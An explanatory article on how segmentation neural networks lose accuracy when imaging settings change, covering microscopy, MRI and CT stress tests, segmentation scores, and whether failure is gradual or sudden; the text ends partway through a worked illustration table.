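# How image segmentation networks lose accuracy when measurement conditions change: gradual and sudden failure

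## What a change in measurement does to a segmentation network

A segmentation network is a neural network that divides an image into regions by giving every pixel a class, such as nanoparticle or background, lesion or healthy tissue, road or pavement. Microscopists use these networks to count and size particles, and radiologists use them to outline tumours. Developers train a network on images whose pixels are already labelled, and those images come from particular instruments at particular settings. When users apply the network to images from another scanner, or taken at another focus or exposure, its accuracy often drops. The segmentation sometimes gets a little worse with every step away from the training conditions, or it stays good for a while and then becomes useless within a narrow range of settings.

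### From pixel scores to a mask

*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) describes segmentation by class as pixel-level classification. For each pixel, the network computes one number per class, a₁ to a_K. The softmax function converts these into probabilities, p_k = exp(a_k) / Σ exp(a_j), which are all positive and sum to one. The mask then assigns each pixel the class with the highest probability. With only two classes, one number per pixel is enough. A sigmoid function maps it to a value between 0 and 1, and everything above 0.5 counts as foreground. *On the Optimal Combination of Cross-Entropy and Soft Dice Losses* (Galdran, Carneiro and González Ballester, 2022) notes that the two methods are equivalent. In both, the mask records only the chosen class and not its probability, so with two classes, pixels at 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label while pixels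 at 0.49 and 0.51 get different ones.

Many of the networks in this field are variants of the U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox introduced for biomedical images in *U-Net* (2015). Its contracting half alternates layers of small filters with steps that halve the resolution, so deeper layers summarise larger areas of the image. Its expanding half restores the resolution step by step, each time combining the result with a copy of the contracting half's output at the same level, which still holds the exact position of edges. The network therefore classifies each pixel from its surroundings as well as from local detail. The original network had 23 filter layers, and for one task, outlining nerve cells in electron microscope images, Ronneberger and colleagues trained it on 30 annotated images plus many distorted copies of them. nnU-Net, a version that configures itself to the dataset,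 is still a strong baseline in *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models* (Basit, Rashid and colleagues, 2026).

A U-Net can have millions of adjustable parameters. Training changes them in small steps until a penalty, computed only on the training images, is low. If those images all share one noise level and one focus, any feature that separates particle from background under those conditions will lower the penalty, whether or not it would work under others.

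Developers usually hold back part of the same data as a test set, so the test set has the same limitation. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) notes that people often assume the score on such a test set represents performance on new clinical images, and that this assumption often fails. The failure is hard to observe because images from routine use come without correct masks. Researchers usually call images in-distribution if they come from the same conditions as the training images, and out-of-distribution otherwise. But a difference in metadata is not enough to tell whether the network will do worse. *Generalization Across Experimental Parameters in Machine Learning Analysis* (Sytwu, Rangel DaCosta and Scott, 2023) starts from this problem in high-resolution electron microscopy, where nobody knew which differences in settings a network would be sensitive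 to.

### The same object, measured differently

Castro and his co-authors also supplied the term acquisition shift. They distinguish the physical object Z (a patient's anatomy, say), the image X that an instrument makes of it, and the mask Y that an annotator draws. An acquisition shift is a change in P(X|Z), the way objects turn into images, and can come from a different scanner, resolution, contrast or imaging protocol. A population shift is a change in P(Z), the mix of objects, as when the new patients are younger. An annotation shift is a change in P(Y|X), as when two clinics would draw different masks on the same image because their rules or their annotators' experience differ.

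Real cases mix changes in the instrument with changes in what it images. In an example from Castro and colleagues, a team trains a brain tumour network on scans from a 3 tesla research scanner, mostly of older patients, and a hospital then uses it with ordinary 1.5 tesla scanners on a population with a different mix of ages. Image quality, brain size and the frequency of tumour types all change. If accuracy fell at that hospital, no one could tell from the drop alone how much of it the scanner caused. The more general term covariate shift does not separate the causes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines it as a change in the images while the rule from image to label stays the same, and lists scanners, protocols and patient populations as its sources. To isolate the instrument's effect, an experimenter has to hold the objects fixed. Sytwu and colleagues did this by imaging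 gold particles of one nominal size at several microscope settings, and by varying particle size and material in separate experiments.

Labels are harder to hold fixed than objects. People draw masks on images, so a blurred or noisy image can lead to a different mask of the same object, and part of the apparent loss then belongs to the annotator. Simulation avoids this. Rangel DaCosta and Scott (2025), in *Contrast transfer functions help quantify neural network out-of-distribution generalization in HRTEM*, computed their masks from a separate simulation of the nanoparticles alone, without the carbon film beneath them, so noise in the image could not affect the label. (HRTEM is high-resolution transmission electron microscopy, which sends electrons through a thin specimen and resolves its atomic structure.)

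The effect of an acquisition shift on an image depends on which setting changes. Changing the electron dose changes the noise but not the particle's outline. Sytwu and colleagues took images at 80, 423 and 884 electrons per square ångström, with pixels 0.02 nanometres wide, or roughly 3, 17 and 35 electrons per pixel. Random counts fluctuate by about the square root of their mean, so even with a perfect detector the noise in a single pixel would be over half the signal at the lowest dose and about a sixth of it at the highest.

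Changing the defocus, the distance between the microscope's focus and a reference plane, can reverse an image's contrast. A microscope passes some spatial frequencies (coarse or fine detail) strongly and others weakly or not at all, as described by its contrast transfer function. This function oscillates, and its sign determines whether a detail appears bright or dark. When defocus is the only lens error, moving from one side of focus to the other flips the sign at every frequency, so bright atoms on a dark background become dark atoms on a bright one. Smaller changes in defocus shift the oscillations and change the texture of both the particle and the background.

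In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the contrast between tissues depends on the echo time, TE, which is the delay between exciting the tissue and recording its echo. The signal decays over this delay as exp(−TE/T2), where T2 is a property of the tissue. Posselt, Avci and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation of acquisition shifts in T2 weighted fluid-attenuated inversion recovery*, measured an average T2 of 94 milliseconds in the white matter of healthy volunteers and 111 in grey matter. This decay alone makes grey matter about 15% brighter than white matter at an echo time of 84 milliseconds and about 28% brighter at 150, the ends of the range they found in practice. Both tissues are darker at the longer echo time, but the contrast between them would still differ after a network divides out overall brightness.

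### What the scores measure

Measuring a loss of accuracy requires a score, and the common scores respond to different things. Cross-entropy loss is calculated from the network's probabilities before they are turned into a mask. If p_i is the probability that the network gave to the correct class of pixel i, the loss is the average of −log p_i over all pixels. With natural logarithms, a pixel's loss is 0.11 when p_i is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, alone or with other quantities, because it changes continuously. Authors sometimes rescale it. Rangel DaCosta and Scott rescaled theirs to between 0 and 1, so their values cannot be compared with raw ones.

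The Dice score works on the finished mask. Let TP be the number of foreground pixels that the mask gets right, FP the number of background pixels that it wrongly marks as foreground, and FN the number of foreground pixels that it misses. Then

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

which runs from 0 to 1 and, as *Metrics reloaded* (2022) lists among its synonyms, is the same as the F1 score. Take an image of 10,000 pixels with a particle of 200. The network marks 180 pixels, 150 of them correctly. So TP = 150, FP = 30, FN = 50, and Dice is 300/380, or 0.79. Meanwhile 99.2% of all pixels have the right class, because most of the image is easy background. Correct background pixels do not enter the Dice formula, which is the reason for using it on small objects.

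Intersection over union (IoU) divides the same overlap by the combined area, TP / (TP + FP + FN), here 150/230 or 0.65. Its mean over classes, mIoU, is the usual score for street scenes. For a single mask, either score can be calculated from the other using IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice), as given in *Metric Hub* (2026). But the two are not proportional. A fall in Dice from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers IoU from 1.0 to 0.82, while a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers it only from 0.18 to 0.11. *Deep learning automates bidimensional and volumetric tumor burden measurement from MRI* (2022) describes IoU as penalizing single bad masks more than Dice does.

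Neither score measures how many objects the network finds. Suppose a scan shows one lesion of 1,000 voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels) and five lesions of 8 voxels each, and the network outlines the large one perfectly but misses the rest. Dice is 0.98, yet a neurologist following multiple sclerosis would call the result a failure, because a new small lesion may be exactly what the scan was meant to find. Lesion F1 applies the same formula to lesions instead of pixels, with detected lesions as TP, false reports as FP and missed lesions as FN, and gives 2/7, or 0.29. This example is extreme, but Basit and colleagues found the same tendency in real scans, where Dice was about 0.78 and most of the missed lesions were small.

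Lesion F1 also has a weakness, because it depends on what counts as a detection. Basit and his co-authors split both masks into connected regions, pair them one to one, and require an IoU above 0.35. *SegHeD+* (2024) requires an overlap of at least 10% of the true lesion's volume and also sets an upper limit. *TimeLesSeg* (2026) requires only one shared voxel. The same masks can therefore get different lesion scores in different papers, so comparing scores across papers is worth little unless the rule is the same.

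### Gradual and sudden failure

A degradation curve plots a score against the size of the acquisition shift, for instance Dice against defocus. Failure is gradual if the loss grows steadily with the shift, so that measurements at nearby settings predict it. It is sudden if a large loss occurs over a small part of the tested range and scores at smaller shifts did not predict it. An older engineering term is graceful degradation, which *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) defines as a gradual decrease in performance "without abrupt collapse". That definition concerns broken neurons and hardware, which one can count. An acquisition shift has no such natural unit, so a claim of sudden failure is meaningful only if it gives numbers for "large" and "small".

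Even with numbers, whether a failure looks gradual or sudden depends on how the curve is drawn, including which score is plotted. If the predicted lesion probability for a faint lesion's pixels falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.4 as the echo time shortens, the cross-entropy on those pixels rises smoothly from 0.51 to 0.92, but the lesion vanishes from the mask all at once when the probability crosses 0.5. Some jumps come purely from convention. When an image contains no lesion and the network marks none, Dice is 0/0, and the challenge rules that Galdran and colleagues followed set it to 1. A single wrongly marked pixel then lowers the score to 0.

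The choice of axis matters as much, because it changes the apparent shape of the loss. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports Dice scores of 0.764 on clean images, 0.517 after mild noise and blur, and 0.186 after strong noise and blur. Plotted as three evenly spaced levels, these scores lie nearly on a straight line. But the standard deviation of the added noise was 0, 0.02 and 0.10, and when the scores are plotted against it, the curve is about three times as steep over the first fifth of the range as over the rest. Noise isn't the right axis either, because blur changed at the same time, as did resolution at the strong level. Three points of this kind establish a large loss but provide very little evidence about its shape.

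An average score can completely hide sudden failures in individual images. Suppose each of a hundred images keeps a Dice score of 0.9 up to its own defocus threshold and drops to 0.1 beyond it, with the thresholds spread evenly over the range. As defocus increases, the mean score falls in a nearly straight line from 0.9 to 0.1. Halfway along, the mean is 0.5, although no image has that score. The gradual decline in the average helps someone who measures thousands of particles and reports their mean size, but it doesn't help a patient whose scan is past its threshold.

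Whether a network fails gradually or suddenly determines how much testing is enough. Suppose a network scores 0.85 at two focus settings 5 nanometres apart. If its score never changes by more than 0.01 per nanometre, it cannot fall below 0.825 between them. Posselt and colleagues found gradual change of this kind when they tested two lesion networks on simulated scans at 49 combinations of echo time and a second timing setting. A quadratic surface closely described the average lesion F1 (R² of 0.98 and 0.99). Such a surface has six coefficients, so in principle six well-placed settings could have determined it, and they concluded that later studies could use far fewer tests. Without a limit on how fast the score can change, tests at two settings do not show how low it falls between them. A network could pass at 84 and 150 milliseconds but collapse between 110 and 115, and a finer grid would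 only narrow the gaps in which a collapse could lie. A few tested points can show that a proposed limit is wrong but cannot establish that it holds, so the limit has to come from another source.

In 2023, Sytwu and colleagues reported that their networks for finding nanoparticles did not carry over from one microscope setting to another. In 2025, Rangel DaCosta and Scott, who both co-wrote the earlier paper, reported that such networks fail smoothly and predictably as imaging conditions move away from those used in training.

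## Testing a network across a range of acquisition settings

The two findings come from different kinds of test image, real micrographs in 2023 and simulated ones in 2025. A tester can also degrade existing images with generic corruptions such as noise, blur or altered contrast, which takes almost no effort. New images of the same specimen contain all the instrument's real effects, but few laboratories can make them at more than a few settings. A simulation can cover hundreds of settings, but its images are only as accurate as the physics it models. Generic corruptions require no knowledge of the instrument, so it is often unclear which settings they correspond to.

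### Imaging the same specimen again

*Multi-Scanner Canine Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma Histopathology Dataset* (Wilm, Fragoso and colleagues, 2023) contains images of 44 slides of skin tumours from dogs, each digitised on five slide scanners. Annotators outlined the tissue on one scanner's images. The team then aligned the scans by software, transferred the outlines to the other four sets and checked them by eye. The tissue and labels are therefore the same for every scanner, whereas an earlier collection divided 200 breast cancer cases among four scanners, which mixes the effect of the scanner with that of the cases.

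The team trained one U-Net per scanner on 30 of the slides and tested each network on nine other slides, each imaged by all five scanners. Every network did well on its own scanner, with an mIoU between 0.82 and 0.86. On the other scanners, the drop in mIoU depended on the training scanner. The network trained on the Aperio CS2 lost at most 0.08 and the one trained on the NanoZoomer S210 at most 0.12, but the one trained on the Pannoramic 1000 lost up to 0.38.

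Wilm and colleagues suspect that a processing step caused the large loss, since the Pannoramic's images resemble those of the CS2 in colour, sharpness and contrast. To save time, the Pannoramic locates the tissue and sets every pixel outside a box around it to pure white, which removes dust and other debris from the background. A network trained on such images can learn to treat only perfectly white areas as background, and the one trained on the Pannoramic's images did misclassify many background areas on the other scanners. Someone simulating a change of scanner from its optics and colours would probably not have thought to include this step, and catching such effects is the best argument for using real images.

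Measuring a degradation curve requires varying one setting on one instrument. Comparing five scanners doesn't do this, because they have no natural order and differ in optics, sensor and software at once. *CNN stability training improves robustness to scanner and IHC-based image variability* (2023) takes a small step toward such a curve with a network that finds epithelium in stained cervical tissue. Poor focus reduced the network's area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, about as much as a change of scanner did. The area was 0.986 on the training scanner, 0.919 on out-of-focus scans, and 0.928 and 0.905 on two other scanners.

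Repeat imaging is useful even when nobody has drawn correct masks, because a network's masks of the same object should agree with each other. In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 tissue slides on five scanners and cut out 480 matching regions. For each of the ten pairs of scanners, they calculated the Dice score between the network's two masks of the same region. A network trained on images from two of the five scanners, without special colour augmentation, had an average Dice score of 0.849, and 0.756 for the worst pair. Matching the regions also made colour differences between the scanners easier to see. These differences looked minor when the researchers plotted colour statistics for all regions together, because the scanners overlapped so much, but all but one of the other scanners separated clearly once they subtracted each region's value on a reference scanner.

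Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, since the predictions of a network that labels every pixel as background agree perfectly. When Ryu and colleagues rewarded consistency too heavily in training, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell.

In MRI, the equivalent is a travelling subject, a volunteer whom several sites scan in turn. *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time* (Kondrateva, Barg and Vasiliev, 2025) analyses 15 sessions of one such person with the network FastSurfer. In the first five sessions, which took place on consecutive days on the same scanner, the measured volume of the left hippocampus was 4.42 to 4.44 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over the sessions on other scanners, it ranged from 4.16 to 4.53, with a standard deviation of 0.10. For the right amygdala, the standard deviation rose from 0.008 to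 0.11. The five repeats show how much the output varies when the scanner stays the same, which provides a baseline for interpreting the other results. *CATNUS* (2025) applies the same design to small nuclei in the thalamus and scores stability by the standard deviation of each volume divided by its mean.

The main obstacle is the extra scanning that each additional setting requires. A second CT scan exposes a person to more radiation and requires ethical approval and consent. Posselt and colleagues scanned each of their volunteers with five versions of one MRI protocol, which left time for only a rough measurement of the tissues' properties.

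### Degrading existing images

Many robustness tests use a set of 15 corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 for image classifiers. It includes noise, blur, artificial snow, frost and fog, changes in brightness and contrast, and compression, each at five severities. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores on such images track scores in real bad weather. They used networks ranging from the original U-Net to recent transformers, all trained on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. They measured each network's mIoU on Cityscapes validation images under each corruption at severity 3, and on ACDC, a collection of real street scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night. They then calculated the correlation between the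 two sets of scores across networks.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost tracked real fog much better than artificial fog did, so the name of a corruption is evidently a poor guide to which real condition it represents. The weak result for night is less surprising, because night brings headlights, reflections and sensor noise, which a change in brightness does not reproduce.

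Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for relative comparisons. The correlation of 0.759 supports using them to rank networks, but not to predict how much accuracy one network will lose. Suppose three networks score 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 on corrupted images and 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 in real fog. The correlation is 1 and the ranking is identical, but each corrupted score is 0.30 higher than the score in fog. Correlation is unaffected by a constant offset between the two sets of scores, such as the 0.30 here, or by a change of scale.

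Even the ranking is uncertain. A straight line accounts for 58% of the variation between networks for the mean, 12% for fog and 7% for night (the squared correlations). Part of the 58% may also have little to do with robustness. The correlation is between scores, not losses in accuracy, so a network that is better at segmenting streets will tend to score higher on both sets. Subtracting each network's score on clean images before calculating the correlation would remove this effect.

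Severity levels are also hard to relate to real instruments. The team chose level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong for the task. This is a sensible way to reveal differences between networks, but it bases the test on the networks' performance rather than on anything a camera or microscope does, so users can't look up the severity that applies to their own instrument.

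A network can look robust if it is tested only under mild corruptions. Basu (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts*, tested the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines whatever a user points to, on 1,051 CT slices of the spleen. None of ten corruptions changed the mean Dice score of 0.9145 by as much as 0.01, and the stronger blur raised it by 0.0076. Basu took this as evidence of stability under moderate differences between scanners. But SAM was given a box drawn around the correct mask, which supplied the spleen's location and extent, and Basu acknowledges that this is a best case. Basu also had no second scanner to check whether the chosen blur and noise resemble a real difference between machines. The slices came from only 41 scans, so they amount to far fewer than 1,051 independent cases.

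Corrupting test images can still reveal which kinds of change a network handles poorly. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a microscopy network lost little accuracy under blur, noise and compression, but the strongest contrast change lowered its Dice score to 0.88 and a score computed only on the mask's boundary to 0.26. A laboratory with those results would know to check illumination and staining before focus, but not how far it could adjust the lamp before the masks became unreliable.

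Averages over many corruptions lose even this information. In *ROSE-SAM3* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a network for aerial and satellite images scored a mean mIoU of 57.3% on eight clean datasets and 54.7% under six families of corruption. This small difference could come from small losses under every corruption, or from a large loss under one corruption and none under the others. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which comes from the same university group as Agnihotri's study and benchmarks 76 segmentation networks, therefore uses the worst score over all corruptions. In Agnihotri's comparison, this worst score also correlated slightly better than the mean with performance in real bad weather.

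### Simulating the change from the physics

A physical simulation lets a tester measure the shift in the units of an instrument setting. A tester who varies the simulated echo time or dose can report the echo time in milliseconds, or the fraction of the dose, at which the network fails, and users can compare this value with the settings on their own instruments.

The simplest simulations discard information. *REFORM-3D* (2026), a framework for testing three-dimensional medical image models, makes copies of one CT scan at slice spacings of 1, 3 and 5 millimetres. Its main evidence comes from comparing these copies, and it uses comparisons among different scans with different native spacings only as supporting observations. The original scan must have thin slices, because software can merge thin slices but can't recover detail that a thick slice never recorded. For the same reason, one can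 add noise to a high-dose image to imitate a lower dose, but can't recover a high-dose image from a low-dose one.

Simulations can also underestimate how much accuracy a network loses. When *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) compared one network on several types of scan, its results on simulated cone-beam CT, a lower-quality form of CT, stayed close to those on the original CT images, but its results on real cone-beam scans were worse. The real scans may show different patients, which could also explain the gap, but this is the pattern we would expect if the simulation left out something that affects accuracy.

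Posselt and colleagues went further than removing information. They worked out what the tissue in a real MRI scan is made of and recomputed the scan for other timings. Their target was FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery), the type of scan on which radiologists look for multiple sclerosis lesions. In a FLAIR scan, the machine first inverts the magnetisation of the tissue and lets it recover for the inversion time, TI. It then excites the tissue and records the echo after the echo time, TE. Fluid recovers slowly, and the usual TI catches it as its signal passes through zero, so fluid appears black and nearby lesions stand out. The signal of one tissue is

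s = ρ · [1 − 2·exp(−TI/T1) + exp(−(TR − TE_last)/T1)] · exp(−TE/T2).

Here ρ is the density of hydrogen nuclei, T1 is the tissue's recovery time, T2 is its decay time, TR is the time between repetitions, and TE_last is the time of the last echo in a series. In white matter, the team measured a T1 of 999 milliseconds and a T2 of 94 milliseconds. With these values, lengthening TE from 84 to 150 milliseconds halves the signal, while lengthening TI from 2,200 to 2,900 milliseconds raises it by only 14%.

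A pixel often contains more than one tissue, so the simulated image adds up their contributions:

S(r) = κ · [Σ PV_t(r) · s_t + S_tex(r)].

PV_t(r) is the fraction of pixel r that tissue t fills, where t is grey matter, white matter, fluid or lesion. S_tex is a texture map, and κ is an unknown factor by which the scanner scales its stored values. Posselt and colleagues obtained these quantities in the following order:

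1. They located normal tissues with an existing segmentation network and took the lesions from experts' masks.
2. They estimated the tissue fractions from a second type of scan, which standard examinations include. Lesions look like grey matter there, so they set the grey matter fraction to zero inside lesions and calculated the split between lesion and white matter from the FLAIR scan itself.
3. They adjusted ρ, T1 and T2 until the simulated contrast between tissues matched the real one. For each pair of tissues they used the difference of the signals divided by their sum, in which κ cancels.
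4. They calculated κ from pixels that contain a single tissue, on the assumption that texture averages to zero there.
5. They subtracted the simulated tissue signal from the real image and kept the remainder as the texture map, which holds noise, artefacts and anything else that the equation omits.

To simulate a new protocol, they changed TE and TI in the equation and added the same texture back.

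Because the texture map is whatever remains, the simulation reproduces the original image almost exactly at the original settings, even if its tissue values are wrong. For both networks, lesion F1 scores on real and simulated baseline images differed only in the fourth decimal place. This confirms that the steps fit together, but it isn't evidence that the simulated images are accurate at other settings.

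The team scanned ten healthy volunteers with five FLAIR protocols. The central protocol had a TE of 112 ms and a TI of 2,500 ms, and the four outer ones combined a TE of 84 or 150 ms with a TI of 2,200 or 2,900 ms. The team then simulated the four outer protocols from the central scan and compared the mean signals with those in the real scans. The simulation was off by 12 to 19% in white matter, 7 to 9% in grey matter and 22 to 75% in fluid.

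Most of the white matter error comes from the fitting step, which gave white matter a T2 of 69 milliseconds instead of the 94 that the team derived from the scans at two echo times. In the equation, that difference alone makes white matter about 14% too dark at a TE of 150 milliseconds and 11% too bright at 84. The fluid error arises because the signal is near zero, where small absolute errors become large relative ones, and because the TI at which it reaches zero is uncertain. In the volunteers' central protocol, the fluid signal vanishes at a TI of about 2,480 milliseconds with the fitted T1 of 4,376, but at about 2,010 with the measured T1 of 3,176.

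Posselt and colleagues argue that a stress test does not need exact tissue values, because real patients vary by similar amounts and random values within a realistic range represent such a group. This is reasonable for errors in both directions, but the error in white matter was consistently in one direction. If it carried over to the test images, white matter would be too bright at short echo times, lesions would stand out too little and the simulated loss of accuracy would be too large, unless the lesions' T2 was wrong in the same proportion. The volunteers' scans could not show whether this happened, because healthy people have no lesions. The volunteers were also scanned at 3 tesla, whereas the patients in the stress test were scanned at 1.5 tesla.

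### From a grid of tests to a working range

For the stress test, Posselt and colleagues trained two networks, an nnU-Net and a SegResNet, on 99 scans from five public collections that used various scanners and protocols. They tested the networks on 20 other patients, whose real scans had a TE of 140 milliseconds and a TI of 2,800 milliseconds. These patients came from the only open dataset that listed all the timings the simulation needs. The team averaged the lesion F1 over the patients at each of 49 combinations of seven TE values and seven TI values. On the baseline images, nnU-Net scored 0.61 and SegResNet 0.44.

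The quadratic surface fits nnU-Net's averages with an R² of 0.982 and SegResNet's with 0.991. With times in milliseconds, the published coefficients for nnU-Net give

F1 = −2.95 + 2.24·10⁻²·TE + 9.42·10⁻⁴·TI − 6.48·10⁻⁵·TE² − 7.59·10⁻⁸·TI² − 8.14·10⁻⁷·TE·TI.

The paper uses this surface mainly to compare the influence of TE and TI, but it can also be turned into a working range. At the baseline TI of 2,800, it reduces to

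F1 = −0.907 + 0.02012·TE − 0.0000648·TE².

This parabola peaks at 0.02012 / (2 × 0.0000648), or about 155 milliseconds, where F1 is 0.65. If a hospital accepts a loss of up to 0.05 from the peak, the echo time can differ from the peak by up to √(0.05 / 0.0000648), or about 28 milliseconds, which gives limits of about 127 and 183 milliseconds. The longest echo time tested was 150 milliseconds, so both the peak and the upper limit lie outside the tested range. The test therefore supports a range of 127 to 150 milliseconds at this TI.

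| TE (ms), at TI 2,800 ms | nnU-Net, fitted lesion F1 | SegResNet, fitted lesion F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 112 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 127 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 140 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 150 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The limit depends on the tolerance, and moves to about 116 milliseconds if the hospital accepts a loss of 0.10. The steepness of the curve at the limit also matters. At 127 milliseconds, each further millisecond lowers the score by about 0.004, compared with 0.009 at 84 milliseconds. The same calculation for SegResNet gives a lower limit near 117 milliseconds, so the weaker network has the wider working range. A range defined by the loss from a network's own peak shows how sensitive the network is, and has to be read together with the peak score.

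These limits are approximate. At the baseline settings, the nnU-Net formula gives 0.64, but the measured score was 0.61, a gap of more than half the tolerance. Rounding of the coefficients can explain at most about half of this gap. Posselt and colleagues also describe a seventh term in the surface, in (TE·TI)², but their table lists no coefficient for it. If that term accounted for the whole gap, the peak would move to about 152 milliseconds and the lower limit to about 124, so the omission has little effect on the result. The small number of patients matters more. With a standard deviation of 0.15 between 20 patients, the mean F1 has a standard error of 0.03, although comparing the same patients at two settings is more precise.

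The published coefficients suggest that TI affects the networks nearly as much as TE does over the range tested. Posselt and colleagues write that TE has more influence because its coefficients are larger, but a coefficient gives the effect of one millisecond, and the grid covered 66 milliseconds of TE against 700 of TI. Over the full range, the fitted F1 for nnU-Net changes by 0.33 with TE (at a TI of 2,800) and by 0.31 with TI (at a TE of 140). For SegResNet the changes are 0.21 and 0.17. The working range therefore has to be defined by TE and TI together. If a hospital kept TE at 140 but shortened TI from 2,800 to 2,500, F1 would fall from 0.64 to 0.51 according to the fit, well outside the tolerance. The predictions for TI deserve less trust than those for TE, because TI strongly affects the signal of fluid, which the simulation reproduced worst.

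Posselt and colleagues regard absolute predictions as uncertain and write that safe settings can be assessed only roughly. They add that real protocols rarely combine the extreme values of both timings, so the corners of the grid may exaggerate the losses hospitals would see. Scanning a few patients with lesions at echo times on either side of 127 milliseconds would test the estimate much better than simulating a finer grid.

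Fitting a quadratic surface could avoid more tests as the number of settings grows. Seven values for each of three settings make 343 combinations, while a full quadratic surface in three settings has only 10 coefficients. With four settings, there are 2,401 combinations and 15 coefficients. However, the team has so far checked the quadratic shape for only two networks and two timings.

### Newer simulations, and a test on CT dose

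Several later papers improve on the weak steps of this simulation. *Physics-informed self-supervised generation of digital brain MRI phantoms from weighted images* (2026) trains a network to estimate T1, T2 and hydrogen density for every pixel from ordinary brain scans, whereas Posselt and colleagues used one value per tissue. It then passes these maps to a full scanner simulator, which reproduces the raw measurements as well as the final brightness. *Reverse Imaging for Wide-spectrum Generalization of Cardiac MRI Segmentation* (2025) uses the same three properties to recompute one type of heart scan as another.

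*Retrospective macromolecular pool fraction mapping from conventional clinical MRI* (2026) calculates a correction factor for the echo time (TE). Most FLAIR scans record a long train of echoes with varying pulses, so their T2 contrast differs from what the equation predicts for the TE in the file. Without such a correction, a limit of 127 milliseconds applies only to protocols with a similar echo train. One of Posselt and colleagues' training collections used a three-dimensional FLAIR scan with a nominal TE of 392 milliseconds, and its contrast cannot be compared with that of the test scans from the nominal TEs alone.

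The closest recent counterpart to the FLAIR stress test deals with radiation dose. Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics*, started from 50 chest CT scans for which both the full-dose image and a version at 10% of the dose were available. The difference between the two is an image of the noise. Since the variance of this noise is proportional to 1/dose, they could imitate any dose D (as a fraction of the full dose) by adding the noise image multiplied by

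a = √[(1/D − 1) / (1/0.1 − 1)],

which is 0.58 for a quarter of the dose and 1.9 for 3%. In this way they made images from 75% down to 1%, and segmented them with TotalSegmentator, a version of nnU-Net that outlines 117 structures. The noise keeps its realistic grain, but Li and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates electronic noise at the lowest doses. The simulation is therefore least reliable where the networks are most likely to fail.

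Dice scores fell steadily as dose decreased for every organ. The liver and lungs kept high scores at low dose, but the first lumbar vertebra did worse. At the lowest doses, the network sometimes failed to produce a usable mask of the vertebra. These scores compare each mask with the network's own mask at full dose, so they do not count errors the network already made at full dose.

Li and colleagues also analyzed real scans of 22 people, each scanned at two doses in one session. Measurements from the two scans correlated strongly (R² above 0.89) for everything except calcium in the coronary arteries. This supports the finding that many measurements remain reliable after a large reduction in dose. It can't confirm the shape of the simulated curves, because there were only two doses and the lower-dose scans also used a different tube voltage and filter.

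A dose that one network tolerates may be too low for another. In *Task-Adaptive Low-Dose CT Reconstruction* (2025), a different pre-trained network scored a Dice of 0.874 on full-dose scans and 0.026 on low-dose ones. A standard reconstruction method raised the low-dose score to 0.307, so the score also depended on how software turned the measurements into an image.

Li and colleagues used a helpful method to find out why a measurement fails. Doctors can estimate bone density from the average brightness inside the first lumbar vertebra, but this estimate can be wrong because the segmentation mask is inaccurate or because the low dose has shifted the brightness. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues combined the low-dose image with the full-dose mask, and the full-dose image with the low-dose mask. Classification of osteoporosis agreed with the full-dose result in 98% of cases down to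 a quarter of the full dose, then became sharply worse. With the full-dose mask, it stayed fairly accurate even at very low doses, so segmentation was the main cause. For fatty liver, the mask stayed accurate but the brightness shifted. Correcting that shift raised the agreement at 3% of the full dose from 88% to 96%.

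## Scoring the loss and judging whether it is gradual or sudden

In Li and colleagues' simulated CT scans, Dice scores fell steadily as the dose was reduced, but the osteoporosis classification based on the network's masks worsened sharply below a quarter of the full dose. A cutoff can produce this contrast, because an error in the mask changes a patient's classification only if it pushes the measured bone density across the cutoff. Before concluding that a network fails suddenly, a reader has to check how much of the curve's shape comes from the choice of score, averaging method and horizontal axis.

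### The same decline under several scores

An illustration with invented numbers shows how large the effect of the score can be. A network gives every pixel one number and marks the pixel as foreground if the number is positive. Call this number the pixel's margin. Suppose that the margins of an image's foreground pixels follow a normal distribution with mean 3 − s and standard deviation 1, where s is the size of the acquisition shift. Each unit of shift then lowers the margins by the same amount. The share of foreground pixels that the network finds, its recall, is

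r = Φ(3 − s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the network marks no background pixels by mistake, IoU equals r and Dice equals 2r/(1 + r).

| Shift s | Mean margin | Cross-entropy | Dice | Lesion detected (IoU above 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.08 | 1.00 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.99 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.91 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.67 | yes |
| 4 | −1 | 1.41 | 0.27 | no |
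| 5 | −2 | 2.18 | 0.04 | no |

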